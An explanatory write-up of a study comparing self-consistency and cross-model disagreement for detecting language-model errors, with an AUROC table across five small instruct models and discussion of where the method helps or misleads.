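A second model can contradict an error that the first model repeats in every sample. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampled at T = 0.7. Among the 5% of answers that were most consistent across a model's own samples, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

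On TriviaQA, they also compared using other models with drawing more samples from the same one.

| Model | AUROC, 5 samples | AUROC, 20 samples | AUROC, one sample from each of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Granite-3.0-8B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Extra samples raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.06, so a little of the model's uncertainty was too rare to appear in five samples, although Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that extra samples don't help. Using different models raised the AUROC much more. The researchers graded only about 100 questions per dataset, so small differences between models could be chance, but the advantage of using different models appears in all five rows.

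They did not raise the temperature, which might have helped more than the extra samples did. In another experiment, which comes closer to testing whether randomness is enough, they replaced the other models with copies of the original with random noise added to their weights. This sometimes improved error detection, but generally by less than using different models did. Raising the temperature also adds randomness without adding knowledge, although it changes the scores rather than the weights.

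The success of cross-model disagreement therefore doesn't show that the first model had hidden uncertainty, because the second model may have learned something the first did not. Cross-model disagreement can also mislead when the first model is the better one. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and including the others' answers lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

The method also depends on the models making different mistakes. It raised the average AUROC from 0.58 to 0.73 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but only from 0.53 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain on TruthfulQA to the many acceptable ways of answering its questions. Shared misconceptions would have the same effect, since models that had all learned the same false claim would give the same wrong answer at any temperature that left their text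 readable.
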